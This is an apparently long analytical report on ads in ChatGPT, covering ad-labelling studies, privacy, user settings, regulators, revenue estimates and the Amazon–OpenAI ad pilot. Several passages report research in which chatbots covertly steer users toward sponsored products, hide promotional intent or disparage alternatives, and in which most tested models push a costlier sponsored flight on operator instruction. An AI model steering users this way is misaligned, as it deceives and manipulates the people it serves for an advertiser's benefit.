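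The promise to label ads is the easiest to check. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, by the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry self-regulatory group, contains screenshots the group took in May 2026. They show labelled ads outside ChatGPT's responses, including one for Volkswagen. Screenshots can't prove that every ad has a label, but users can report unlabelled ads. In the image-generation test, a labelled ad appears while the user waits for a picture and disappears when the picture is ready.

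But people don't always notice labels. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that included product recommendations in its answers. They gave 179 people a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. About half of those with labelled ads didn't notice the label, and only four people clicked it to learn more.

Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, partly because some mistook the advertisers' links for sources. When the ads were labelled, participants found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Each combination of model and ad type had only about 30 participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

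A much larger study measured what people chose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 US eBook readers to pick a book using either a search page or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. Participants who noticed promotion guessed which books were promoted. The detection score in the table is the average share of each participant's guesses that were correct, with a zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

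| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of search results, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, neutral description, no label | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| The chatbot promoted them, no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The chatbot promoted them, with a label and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The chatbot promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

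The chatbot's arguments led people to choose sponsored books more often, while merely listing those books first in a chat had no significant effect compared with the search page. When the chatbot argued for a book, the label and warning reduced choices of sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. One reason may be that the chatbot often steered people by adding caveats about the other books, which a label on the sponsored book doesn't reveal.

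ChatGPT's ads are more like the neutral listings, provided the model really has no information about them. Unlike those listings, they are labeled and appear outside the recommendations, so the 26.8% figure doesn't predict their effect. The other results show why keeping advertisers from influencing the answer matters more than labeling the ads. If an advertiser could influence the answer, a "sponsored" tag below it would give users little protection.

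Many models would follow such an instruction. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier research in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when their operator nudged them to. Users may be able to counter this by asking for a table. Of four such requests tested in the paper, the most effective cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero for two OpenAI models. The tests don't show that OpenAI gives ChatGPT such instructions.

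*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment closest to ChatGPT's format. It kept the question, the answer and the ad's message the same, and tested the ad in four positions, with and without a label. People compared the versions in pairs, making 18,576 judgments about 258 conversations.

When the ad was labelled, people preferred it after the answer. That position scored 0.364 for preference, where 0.25 would mean no preference, while an ad before the answer scored 0.176. When the ad wasn't labelled, they preferred it late within the answer. People also said they would be most likely to click a labelled ad if it came at the end, so OpenAI's choice of position seems reasonable for both users and advertisers. But every version contained an ad, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would rather have none.

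Image ads may not bother people more than text ads. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,063 people, in which an ad's format (text, image or video) had no significant effect on how people engaged with a chatbot. Longer ads did better than shorter ones, and the paper suggests this may be because very short ads caused more frustration.

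None of these experiments used ChatGPT's real ads, and the evidence on trust is mixed. In a February 2026 Ipsos survey, 63% of US adults said ads would make them trust AI search results less, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*. In a March announcement, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users dismissed few ads, but didn't define the metrics or give figures. Both findings could be right, since people who trust ChatGPT a little less may keep using it because it is free.

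### What advertisers and Amazon can learn

OpenAI promises to keep conversations private from advertisers, but its own ad system uses them to choose ads. AdExchanger reported that a former OpenAI researcher, who resigned after the company announced ads, objected to choosing ads based on what people confide, such as medical fears. The researcher warned that this could enable manipulation that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

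Advertisers receive only totals in their reports, and OpenAI says it never gives them users' names, email addresses, precise locations or IP addresses. If a user messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees those messages but not the rest of the chat. Advertisers can confirm that their own reports contain only totals, but they can't inspect everything OpenAI sends to other companies.

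OpenAI shares some data with other companies. Zoltan reports that its US privacy policy allows it to give "limited information" to certain marketing partners. A spokesperson told Adweek that this can include cookie or device IDs but not conversations. OpenAI also says in the policy that it doesn't "sell" personal data, in the legal sense. Some US state laws treat sharing data for ads on other websites as separate from selling it, and people can opt out of that sharing.

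A click can reveal more than the report does. Suppose a woman clicks the ad for family trips from Minneapolis to Cancún. The travel company doesn't see her conversation, but if the link identifies the ad, the company can guess that she has young children and lives in Minnesota. Its website also receives her IP address, as any website does. If she books, the company can connect these guesses to her name.

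The 25,000-person minimum for targeting a customer list makes it harder to single someone out that way, but a very specific ad can still reveal something about the people who click it. A user worried about this can open the company's website separately instead of clicking.

Advertisers' websites also send information to OpenAI. When Zoltan's website, PrivacyAffairs, tested US telehealth sites in 2026, it found that OpenAI's pixel sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction. OpenAI may therefore receive sensitive information from an advertiser's website even though it keeps ads out of personal health conversations. Outsiders can check this part of the system because they can see what a web page sends from their own browser.

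Under the pilot's published terms, Amazon's involvement changes little for users because OpenAI still chooses the ads and Amazon's reports contain only totals. Neither company has said whether users can tell that an advertiser bought an ad through Amazon. The "About this ad" option explains why someone is seeing an ad, but OpenAI's description of the option doesn't mention how the advertiser bought the ad.

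The risk would be greater if an ad led to Amazon's own store. Many visitors are logged in there, so Amazon could connect the click to a named account and years of purchases. It could also infer something about the conversation from the ad, as the travel company did. A Delta Vacations ad that led to the brand's own website wouldn't give Amazon this information by itself. If Amazon's shopping data influenced who sees an ad, even users who never clicked would be affected, but neither company has confirmed that the data is used this way.

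### What users can turn off

Turning off personalization and turning off ads are separate choices. The table shows what each setting does where OpenAI offers it.

| Choice | Ads? | What OpenAI can use to choose them | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free or Go with full personalization | Yes | Current chat, general location and language, past chats, memory, reactions to earlier ads | None beyond the plan's price |
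| The same, with "Past chats and memory" off | Yes | Current chat, general location and language, reactions to earlier ads | Ads may be less relevant |
| Personalization off | Yes | Current chat, general location and language | Ads may be less relevant |
| Ads-Free on the Free plan | No | Not applicable | Fewer messages; no access to some tools, such as image generation or deep research |
| Plus or Pro | No | Not applicable | A subscription; Plus costs $20 a month in the US |

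With personalization off, someone who asks about beaches may still see the Cancún ad, but last week's conversation about Mexico should no longer affect which ads they see. Users can also delete their ad history and the topics OpenAI has recorded for ads without deleting their chats. OpenAI may keep the deleted ad data on its servers for up to 30 days.

To remove ads without paying, a Free user opens Settings, then "Ads controls", selects "Change plan to go ad-free" and chooses "Reduce message limits". Go users, who pay $8 a month in the US, can't use this option and would have to return to the Free plan or upgrade to Plus. Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts have no ads either.

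It is easy to check that ads disappear on an ad-free plan, but harder to check that OpenAI ignores old chats when personalization is off. A researcher could discuss Mexican beaches on one account but not on another, turn off personalization on both, and ask each the same general travel question many times. If the first account kept getting more Cancún ads than the second, the setting might not be working.

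OpenAI says in its FAQ that turning off personalization stops the use of other chats, ad history and ad topics, but it doesn't mention the customer lists that advertisers upload. A past Delta Vacations customer in the US therefore can't tell from the FAQ whether turning off personalization would stop ads aimed at the company's customer list.

The choices also depend on where someone lives. Personalization is on by default where OpenAI offers it, including in the US, according to Zoltan. OpenAI launched ads in 31 European countries on August 24, but without personalization in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT ads hit Europe on Monday, but not the personalized kind*. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that users there will get a choice before personalized ads begin.

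Digiday reports that under OpenAI's European policy, users who agree would allow OpenAI to use their past chats, memory, ad history and data from advertisers. Some other ad platforms claim a "legitimate interest" in targeting people without asking first. In most countries, Meta's AI assistant gives users less control than ChatGPT does. Meta uses conversations with the assistant to target ads on Facebook and Instagram, and Zoltan found no setting that turns this off. Meta doesn't do this in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

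### What regulators have done

On January 22, 2026, six days after OpenAI announced its ad test and before it had shown any ads, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI and six other companies to ask how they would protect users from manipulation, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). His main concern was that companies could blend ads into a conversation so that they looked like any other response. A senator's letter can't force a company to change its ads, but it can put the company's commitments on the record.

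Tests of ChatGPT from outside cannot establish whether ad revenue has affected decisions about the product, but OpenAI's internal records could, and state investigators can demand them. By June, a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating the company, and New York had issued a subpoena for records on advertising, user data and protections for minors, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating.

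Users in Europe may get more public information about ChatGPT's ads. The EU has classified ChatGPT, which has 159 million users, as a search engine under its Digital Services Act, according to *ChatGPT за 200 дней набрал на рекламе $1 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026). The act requires very large search engines that carry ads to publish a searchable archive of them, including who paid for each ad and the main targeting criteria. Researchers could use the archive to check how companies target people in ChatGPT, but it wouldn't show how the model writes its answers.

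## What the revenue milestone shows

On August 31, 2026, ten days before Amazon announced its pilot, OpenAI said ChatGPT Ads had reached a $1 billion annualized revenue run rate less than 200 days after launch. The first ads appeared on February 9, so the business must have reached that rate by August 27.

An annualized run rate scales revenue from a short period up to a year. A rate of $1 billion equals about $2.7 million a day, or $83 million a month, and doesn't mean that OpenAI had earned $1 billion from ads. Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026) explains the figure as a month's revenue multiplied by 12, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify the period. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, found no monthly figure from OpenAI or Dugan, who leads its ad sales.

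OpenAI said the $1 billion excludes the free credits it has given advertisers, according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate*. Many advertisers have used these credits to pay for some of their ads, so including them could have inflated the total.

### From $100 million to $3 billion

OpenAI has given four figures for the ad business since the launch.

| When | Annualized run rate | Equivalent per day |
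|---|---|---|
| Late March, after about six weeks | $100 million | $0.27 million |
| End of August | $1 billion | $2.7 million |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | $5.5 million |
| After Cyber Monday, November 30 | $3 billion | $8.2 million |

The first figure is an annual run rate, which is easy to mistake for income. In May, Axios described it as more than $100 million that OpenAI had "banked" in six weeks. Six weeks at that rate would have brought in about $11.5 million, and the real amount was probably lower because the business was still growing toward it.

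Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the last two figures at an industry event in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Advertisers spend heavily on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year. EconoTimes doesn't say how many days of revenue Friar's $3 billion annualized rate is based on, and cautions that the pace may have been a holiday peak.

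The number of days makes a large difference. Suppose ads brought in $8.2 million on Cyber Monday and $5.5 million on every other day. The same sales would then produce three very different run rates:

| Period scaled up to a year | Average per day | Annualized run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Monday alone | $8.2 million | $3.0 billion |
| A week that includes it | $5.9 million | $2.1 billion |
| A 30-day month that includes it | $5.6 million | $2.0 billion |

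If Friar extrapolated from one day, the resulting figure is little help in predicting January's revenue. The $2 billion figure is a better guide to the normal pace, although advertisers may already have been spending more in November than they will after the holidays.

The choice of period for the run rate mattered less in August. AdExchanger says a run rate can be misleading, as when an ice cream company projects its annual sales from July, but considers the measure useful for a young business that is growing steadily. If ChatGPT Ads keeps growing, its revenue over the year after August will be well above $1 billion.

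### More advertisers and more countries

ChatGPT Ads had 600 advertisers in late March, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads pilot hits $100M annualized run rate* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* that it had thousands by the Cannes advertising festival in June. It had tens of thousands by the end of August.

The average advertiser was spending much less in August than in March. In March, a $100 million run rate across 600 advertisers was about $167,000 each. In August, $1 billion across 20,000 advertisers, about the fewest that "tens of thousands" could mean, was $50,000 each. This fits with OpenAI's decision to drop its minimum commitment in May. OpenAI says small and medium-sized businesses now make up a "material share" of the ad business but doesn't say how large, so a few big brands could still provide most of the revenue.

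The ads also spread to more countries, but most were added too late to contribute much to the milestone. In early April the ads ran only in the United States, according to Dugan. They reached the United Kingdom in May and 31 more European markets in August, according to The Media Leader's *‘Impressive’ growth, but will it hit lofty targets?* By August 31 OpenAI counted more than 40 countries, roughly three-quarters of them added that month. Europe could have contributed much more to the growth in autumn. OpenAI says advertisers outside the US provide a growing share of revenue, but again gives no number.

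The reported number of countries varies. EconoTimes gives 89 for August, about twice OpenAI's own figure. Rijo's count of 63 in late September includes only countries where advertisers can buy ads.

It is less clear how much of the spending will last. Agencies were complaining about poor performance only days before the announcement, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*. An executive at the agency Mile Marker told AdExchanger that many clients see value in being early. Rajeev Nair of Lifesight, a measurement company that also advertises in ChatGPT, expects the money to stay in test budgets until its effect on other channels is easier to measure. Companies can cut a test budget quickly, so it would help to know how many of the spring advertisers were still buying in autumn, a figure OpenAI didn't include in its announcement.

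### Estimating revenue for 2026

Joining the four figures with straight lines gives a rough estimate of what the ads will actually earn in 2026. The calculation starts from zero on February 9 and places the $100 million figure on March 23, six weeks later. Friar didn't give a date for the $2 billion figure, so the calculation uses November 25, the day before Thanksgiving, and assumes the rate stays there through December.

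The revenue for each period is:

revenue = average run rate × days / 365

| Period | Days | Run rate | Average | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 to March 23 | 42 | $0 to $100 million | $50 million | $6 million |
| March 23 to August 31 | 161 | $100 million to $1 billion | $550 million | $243 million |
| August 31 to November 25 | 86 | $1 billion to $2 billion | $1.5 billion | $353 million |
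| November 25 to December 31 | 36 | $2 billion | $2 billion | $197 million |
| Total | 325 | | | $799 million |

The estimate is therefore about $0.8 billion. It leaves out the Cyber Monday peak, but counting that day at $8.2 million instead of $5.5 million would add less than $3 million. If all of December ran at the $3 billion annual rate, the total would be about $0.88 billion.

Assuming straight-line growth probably makes the estimate somewhat too high, because new businesses often grow by a similar percentage each month and so earn less in the early months than a straight line suggests. With constant percentage growth between March and November, the total would be about $0.72 billion.

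Digiday estimated that OpenAI had earned around $330 million from ads by the end of August, compared with about $249 million in the table. Digiday's figure matches revenue rising steadily from January 1, but the ads started in February and were still earning little in March.

### The $2.5 billion target

The target comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cited one person familiar with OpenAI's recent presentations to investors. OpenAI expected $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. The Information separately reported forecasts of $2.4 billion for 2026, $11 billion for 2027 and $102 billion for 2030. Both reports may rest on the same documents, but they agree so closely that OpenAI probably did give investors numbers like these.

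At $0.8 billion, OpenAI would earn about a third of its $2.5 billion target for 2026. Digiday calculated in August that ads would need to reach a run rate of roughly $12 billion by the end of the year to meet that target. The Cyber Monday figure is a quarter of that rate. By the straight-line estimate, OpenAI had earned about $630 million by the end of November. To meet its target, it would need to earn about $60 million a day in December, more than seven times the rate Friar reported.

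This shortfall was already predictable when OpenAI announced the milestone. In the research firm Emarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* (2026), analyst Nate Elliot said that meeting the target would be "all but impossible".

The forecast for 2030 assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, which works out to about $36 of ad revenue per user each year. In August, OpenAI had a $1 billion run rate and just over a billion weekly users, or about $1 per user. Even if it reached the expected number of users, it would have to earn about 36 times as much from each of them. It could do this by showing more ads, raising prices or showing ads to more of its users, but prices have fallen from their initial $60 CPM.

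Emarketer expects much less, forecasting that advertisers will spend $5.41 billion on AI chatbots in the US in 2030. This forecast covers all chatbots in one country, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's worldwide target, although AdExchanger presents it as a forecast of OpenAI's own revenue. For the US alone, Emarketer expects OpenAI to fall 90% short of its five-year goal, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI’s ad strategy faces a major reality check*.

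Emarketer may be too pessimistic. It also estimated that standalone chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Mode, would together earn less than $1 billion from ads in 2026, apparently counting only the US. ChatGPT alone may come close to that, although some of its revenue comes from other countries.

### Comparing ChatGPT Ads with larger businesses

Amazon and Google publish the ad revenue they earned over a full year, so the fair comparison is with the $0.8 billion estimate for ChatGPT Ads. Using the $3 billion run rate instead would make ChatGPT Ads look nearly four times as large.

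| Business | Period | Ad revenue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Ads | 2026 | About $0.8 billion (estimate) |
| Amazon | 2025 | Nearly $70 billion |
| Amazon | 12 months to September 30, 2026 | $78.0 billion |
| Google | 2025 | $294.7 billion |

The newer figure for Amazon's ad revenue comes from *Amazon's $78bn ad machine now sets the defaults agencies buy inside* (Rijo, 2026). At that pace, Amazon earns as much from ads in four days as ChatGPT may earn in all of 2026. Google earned about that much each day in 2025. Amazon's ad business was also once small, with revenue of $2.95 billion in 2016.

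ChatGPT Ads looks more impressive beside other companies' first years. Battelle (2026) estimates in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* that, adjusted for inflation, Google earned $169 million in the year after it launched AdWords, its search ad service, and Facebook earned $80 million in the year after it put ads in its News Feed. Battelle expected OpenAI's ads to earn about $500 million in their first full year, which now seems too low.

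OpenAI started with a huge audience and could sell to advertisers who already knew how to buy ads online, advantages that Google and Facebook lacked. But Google and Facebook grew while companies were moving their ad budgets from print and television to the internet. Battelle points out that digital ads now take more than 70% of total ad spending, so OpenAI has to win much of its revenue from established rivals. He calculates that even if OpenAI matched Google's growth over five years, it would fall $67 billion short of its forecast.

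Ads are also a small part of OpenAI's revenue. The company told investors that its total annualized revenue for September was almost $50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*. A $1 billion run rate for ads is about 2% of that. The total was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), so ads at $2 billion would have made up about 4% of revenue then.

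The estimated $0.8 billion in actual revenue from ads is a little over 2% of the roughly $35 billion that OpenAI has projected for all of 2026.

Mills (2026) writes in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the $50 billion figure was about $20 billion lower than earlier reports had suggested. Accounting rules don't set a standard way to calculate annualized revenue, so figures from different dates or companies may not be comparable. Anyone tracking ChatGPT Ads would need to check that OpenAI still uses the same period and excludes credits.

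### Why the growth can't be credited to Amazon

The $1 billion run rate reached in August came from advertisers buying through OpenAI, agencies and other technology partners. Amazon's pilot can't have contributed, because it began on September 10.

The later growth, from $1 billion to $2 billion, overlapped with the pilot. But over the same period, OpenAI also opened Ads Manager to many more countries, more technology partners began selling the ads, and the holiday season arrived. Any of these could have contributed to the growth, and neither OpenAI nor Amazon has published how much revenue came from each way of buying the ads.

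Amazon has named only one advertiser in the pilot. It would need roughly 385 to account for a tenth of that $1 billion increase if each spent $50,000 on ads over ten weeks, a rate of $260,000 a year.

Even a breakdown by buying route wouldn't show how much revenue Amazon added. If a travel company moved $50,000 from Ads Manager to the pilot, Amazon's share of ChatGPT ad sales would rise while OpenAI's total ad sales stayed the same. To measure Amazon's contribution, OpenAI would need to know how many of the pilot's advertisers were new to ChatGPT and how much the others had spent there before.

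## Why Amazon and OpenAI made the deal

Amazon doesn't let ChatGPT read its product pages and has its own AI shopping assistant. Yet in June 2026 it bought ads in ChatGPT for its Prime Day sale, and less than three months later it began selling ChatGPT ads to other companies. According to Rijo, Amazon says it started the pilot because people now spend time in chatbots and advertisers want to reach them there. Any other motive has to be inferred from what each company stands to gain.

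### Blocking ChatGPT while advertising in it

In 2025, Amazon changed its robots.txt file, which tells bots which pages to avoid, to exclude two of OpenAI's programs. One fetches live web pages for ChatGPT's answers and the other supplies OpenAI's search engine, according to Emarketer's *Amazon’s ChatGPT ad buy reveals a bigger strategy*. By June 2026, Amazon was blocking around 100 bots, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon buys ads in ChatGPT to promote Prime Day* (2026). It had also won a court order to stop the AI company Perplexity's browser from collecting data in Amazon's store.

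That month, the e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas searched ChatGPT for the best deal on an 11-inch iPad and saw an ad for Prime Day that linked to Amazon's website.

If ChatGPT could crawl Amazon's pages, it could show Amazon's iPad price next to Best Buy's, and a shopper might choose Best Buy without visiting Amazon. But a shopper who clicks an Amazon ad arrives in Amazon's store, where Amazon decides what to show and can sell them other things.

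Amazon also earns most of its ad revenue from ads shown to people comparing products in its store. It doesn't publish a breakdown, but Jeff Green, chief executive of the rival ad-buying company The Trade Desk, said in late 2025 that sponsored listings bring in more than 90% of Amazon's ad revenue, according to AdExchanger. If shoppers compared products in ChatGPT instead, fewer of them would see those listings.

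Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave a different reason for caution on an earnings call. He said the experience with other companies' shopping agents "hasn't gotten great" because they get prices wrong and lack product details and the shopper's history, Emarketer reports. Those problems may be real, but blocking the agents probably makes the first two worse, since a chatbot that can't read Amazon's current price is more likely to give an old one. Jassy expects Amazon to work with outside agents eventually.

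Amazon loses some visitors by blocking ChatGPT. Modern Retail found that ChatGPT, when asked for the best Prime Day deals, linked to Best Buy, Walmart and Williams Sonoma. Judging by Walmart's traffic, the loss was probably small at first. ChatGPT brought Walmart less than 1% of its visits in August 2025. Clicks from other websites made up less than 5% of Walmart's visits that month, and one in five of those clicks came from ChatGPT, according to Similarweb data in Digiday.

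Advertising lets Amazon pay for some of those visitors without opening its catalogue to OpenAI. Amazon probably still has to let OpenAI's review software open the ads' landing pages, because OpenAI won't run the ads otherwise.

### How serious Amazon is as an advertiser

Kaziukėnas told Modern Retail that the Prime Day campaign was "really just a test" and that ads for individual products would be a stronger sign of commitment. Benstead (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a British ad headed "Top Home Finds of 2026", arguing in *Amazon just ran Prime Day ads on ChatGPT* that a company wouldn't use its four most important days of the year to test something it was unsure about. Benstead writes for Adthena, which sells software for monitoring ChatGPT ads, and so has a reason to present them as important.

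Later data suggest that Amazon did more than run a four-day test. It was the top retail advertiser in ChatGPT from April through August, according to Sensor Tower data in a CNBC report that AskFuzz summarizes. *More than 1,400 Brands Have Tested ChatGPT Ads Since Launch* cites earlier Sensor Tower data that put Best Buy first from February 10 to May 24, followed by Target, the sporting-goods chain Scheels and Home Depot. The two rankings seem to conflict, but Best Buy's share had fallen to zero by mid-May, so Amazon could have taken the lead over the summer.

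Even the leading advertiser may have a small share of the ads. Best Buy came first in the spring with only 2.43% of impressions.

### What Amazon stands to gain and lose

Amazon already sells ad space for companies it competes with. Exactly a year before the ChatGPT pilot, Amazon Ads (2025) announced that advertisers would be able to buy ads on Netflix, a rival of Prime Video, through Amazon DSP. Amazon also sells ads on Spotify, which competes with Amazon Music. Advertisers can spend money with these rivals and remain Amazon's clients.

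ChatGPT is a closer rival because Amazon sells conversational ads too. In May 2026, Amazon combined its AI assistants Rufus and Alexa+ into Alexa for Shopping, which answers questions about products and can carry ads. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) contrasts Alexa, which can also complete the purchase, with "surfaces that end at a click-through to a website". Three months after publishing it, Amazon began selling ads in ChatGPT that send shoppers to a website.

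A lamp maker that sells in Amazon's store can advertise through Alexa for Shopping, but Delta Vacations has no products there for Alexa to add to a shopping cart. With ChatGPT, Amazon can offer conversational ads to companies like Delta Vacations too.

Amazon's gain also depends on where the client would otherwise have spent the money. At a hypothetical 10% fee, Amazon would keep about $4,500 of a $50,000 ChatGPT budget. If the client spent the $50,000 on Prime Video ads instead, all of it would be revenue for Amazon. Amazon therefore benefits most from money that would have gone to Google or another outside seller, and its staff have little financial incentive to recommend ChatGPT over Amazon's own ads.

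Amazon may also want to learn what works in ChatGPT. Emarketer suggested that buying ChatGPT ads for itself could give Amazon data to improve its ad platform and influence over how ChatGPT's ads develop. Learning seems the more likely benefit, because Amazon's staff could also use what they learn from clients' ChatGPT campaigns to sell ads on Alexa, and a business with tens of thousands of advertisers would be harder to influence.

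The main risk for Amazon is that the deal strengthens a competing place to shop. Ad revenue helps OpenAI pay for the free version of ChatGPT, and people who get used to asking ChatGPT what to buy may stop starting their searches on Amazon. For now, ChatGPT is a weaker competitor than it might have been, because OpenAI has phased out Instant Checkout, which let people pay without leaving the chat. Purchases now take place in other companies' apps that connect to ChatGPT.

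Refusing the deal wouldn't have removed that risk. OpenAI's ad business had reached a $1 billion run rate without Amazon's help, so Amazon's clients would have kept buying ChatGPT ads elsewhere.

Slowing ad growth probably didn't motivate Amazon. According to *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11% after Prime Day moves* (Rijo, 2026), Amazon's ad revenue grew 26%, excluding currency effects, in the last quarter it reported before the pilot. Growth fell to 11% in the next quarter, a drop Amazon attributed mainly to holding Prime Day in June.

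### What OpenAI stands to gain and lose

OpenAI gets access to Amazon's advertisers, and Amazon's staff do sales and support work that OpenAI would otherwise do. Marketing Dive suggested the deal could bring in many new advertisers while OpenAI prepares to go public. OpenAI was also far behind its ad revenue target for 2026, so it had reason to add sellers quickly.

OpenAI took a similar approach in April, when it began offering its models through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) describes this as a bet that more companies will buy the models if their existing cloud provider sells them. With the ad pilot, OpenAI is likewise betting that more advertisers will buy ChatGPT ads if they can do so through Amazon, where they already buy ads.

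OpenAI's risk is that Amazon controls the relationship with these clients. Amazon's staff can advise a client to move its budget from ChatGPT to streaming TV, and OpenAI may never learn why the client left. Brinsa argues that OpenAI kept the only decision that finally matters, which is what ad runs and when, but this understates Amazon's position. Amazon has also left a large ad platform before, pulling its own US Google Shopping ads in 2025.

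Amazon's influence could grow if it automated campaign planning. Its ad-buying platform now opens by default in a simplified mode in which AI prepares much of the campaign, and Rijo sees Amazon moving toward deciding how its clients' ad budgets are planned. If Amazon added ChatGPT to this mode, a change in its software could greatly increase or reduce OpenAI's ad revenue. Amazon hasn't announced such a plan.

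OpenAI can limit its dependence on Amazon by continuing to sell ads directly and through other partners. That dependence would become a serious problem only if Amazon supplied a large part of OpenAI's ad revenue.

### The investment and the cloud agreements

Amazon and OpenAI had much larger deals with each other before the pilot. OpenAI announced their first cloud agreement in November (OpenAI, 2025), and both companies announced a wider partnership the following February (OpenAI, 2026).

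| Date | Agreement | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| November 3, 2025 | OpenAI buys computing capacity from AWS | $38 billion |
| February 27, 2026 | Amazon invests in OpenAI | $50 billion: $15 billion first, then $35 billion if certain conditions are met |
| February 27, 2026 | OpenAI increases its AWS commitment | A further $100 billion, according to Emarketer |
| February 27, 2026 | The companies develop custom AI models for Amazon's customer-facing applications | Not disclosed |

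Neither company has publicly linked these agreements to the ad pilot, and none of the main terms they listed in February concerns advertising. Modern Retail and Emarketer mention the agreements only as background in their articles about Amazon's Prime Day ads. Executives who already work together may find it easier to agree on an ad deal, though that is only an inference.

Amazon's stake in OpenAI is not a strong reason for the pilot by itself. The February funding round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before $110 billion of new investment, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*. At the resulting $840 billion valuation, Amazon's full $50 billion would buy about 6% of the company, so an extra $100 million of profit for OpenAI would be worth roughly $6 million to Amazon.

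Amazon has more to gain from OpenAI being able to pay its cloud bills, which total $138 billion under the two commitments. But ChatGPT ads may earn roughly $0.8 billion in 2026, less than 1% of that amount, and Amazon's clients probably account for only a small part of the ad revenue.

Jassy's public reasons for the investment are about AI more broadly. In a CNBC interview quoted by Amazon, he predicted that OpenAI would be one of the "very big winners" and said Amazon could help it. On the October 29 earnings call, he said most AWS customers would use several AI models (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). He was talking about cloud computing, but Amazon follows the same strategy when it sells ChatGPT ads alongside Alexa's, earning money from a competitor's product as well as its own.

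### OpenAI's other options

Marketing Dive found OpenAI's choice of Amazon surprising because OpenAI had reportedly discussed a deal with The Trade Desk earlier in 2026. The Trade Desk runs the largest independent DSP and has no online store or shopping assistant that competes with ChatGPT. But it couldn't offer OpenAI the advertisers who already buy ads in Amazon's store.

It isn't publicly known why OpenAI's reported talks with The Trade Desk didn't lead to a deal before Amazon's. The two companies may have disagreed about control, since The Trade Desk's software is designed to judge individual ad slots, while OpenAI insists on choosing the ads itself. This can't have been an obstacle for every DSP, since StackAdapt began selling ChatGPT ads in May.

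OpenAI had also worked with the ad businesses of Target and the supermarket company Albertsons. These are *retail media networks*, which sell ads mainly to the brands in a retailer's stores and use the retailer's shopping data to choose who sees the ads. A cereal maker is a natural customer for Albertsons' network, but a vacation company is not. Amazon's ad business is much larger and serves both kinds of advertiser.

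OpenAI kept its earlier technology partners and has added more since the pilot began, so its deal with Amazon is not broadly exclusive. The contract, which neither company has published, could still include a narrower promise, such as better terms than OpenAI gives other DSPs.

### What the deal means for The Trade Desk

The Trade Desk's revenue fell 0.5% in the third quarter of 2026, its first decline since it went public in 2016 (Rijo, 2026, *Trade Desk revenue drops 0.5%, its first decline since its 2016 IPO*). The slowdown started before Amazon's deal. In August, before the pilot, The Trade Desk was already forecasting a 12% decline for that quarter, PPC Land reported.

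The result was better than that forecast partly because of a one-time deal with an unnamed partner, which nothing identifies as OpenAI. Without the deal, revenue would have fallen about 3.5%, according to *Trade Desk's flat Q3 included 3 points from a partner deal* (Rijo, 2026).

ChatGPT's ad business was also too small to change The Trade Desk's results much. If The Trade Desk had sold a tenth of the ads at the August run rate, those sales would have come to $100 million a year. A hypothetical 20% fee would have earned it $5 million a quarter, less than 1% of its third-quarter revenue of about $736 million.

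In late 2025, Green said ads in AI search were not even a minor concern for The Trade Desk, AdExchanger reported. He also told analysts, for the second quarter in a row, that Amazon wasn't a direct threat. Digiday's *The Trade Desk tries to redraw the competitive map with Amazon* questioned this, pointing to Amazon's efforts to win ad budgets with its data, low prices and partnerships.

By autumn 2026 Green was criticizing Amazon more openly. In October he told advertisers that Google and Amazon run "walled gardens", according to *Trade Desk CEO says Fortune 500 advertisers decide the open internet's fate* (Rijo, 2026). The industry uses the term for companies that keep control of the ads, data and measurement on their own platforms. On the November 9 earnings call, he welcomed AI chatbots as competition for what he called a monopoly in search.

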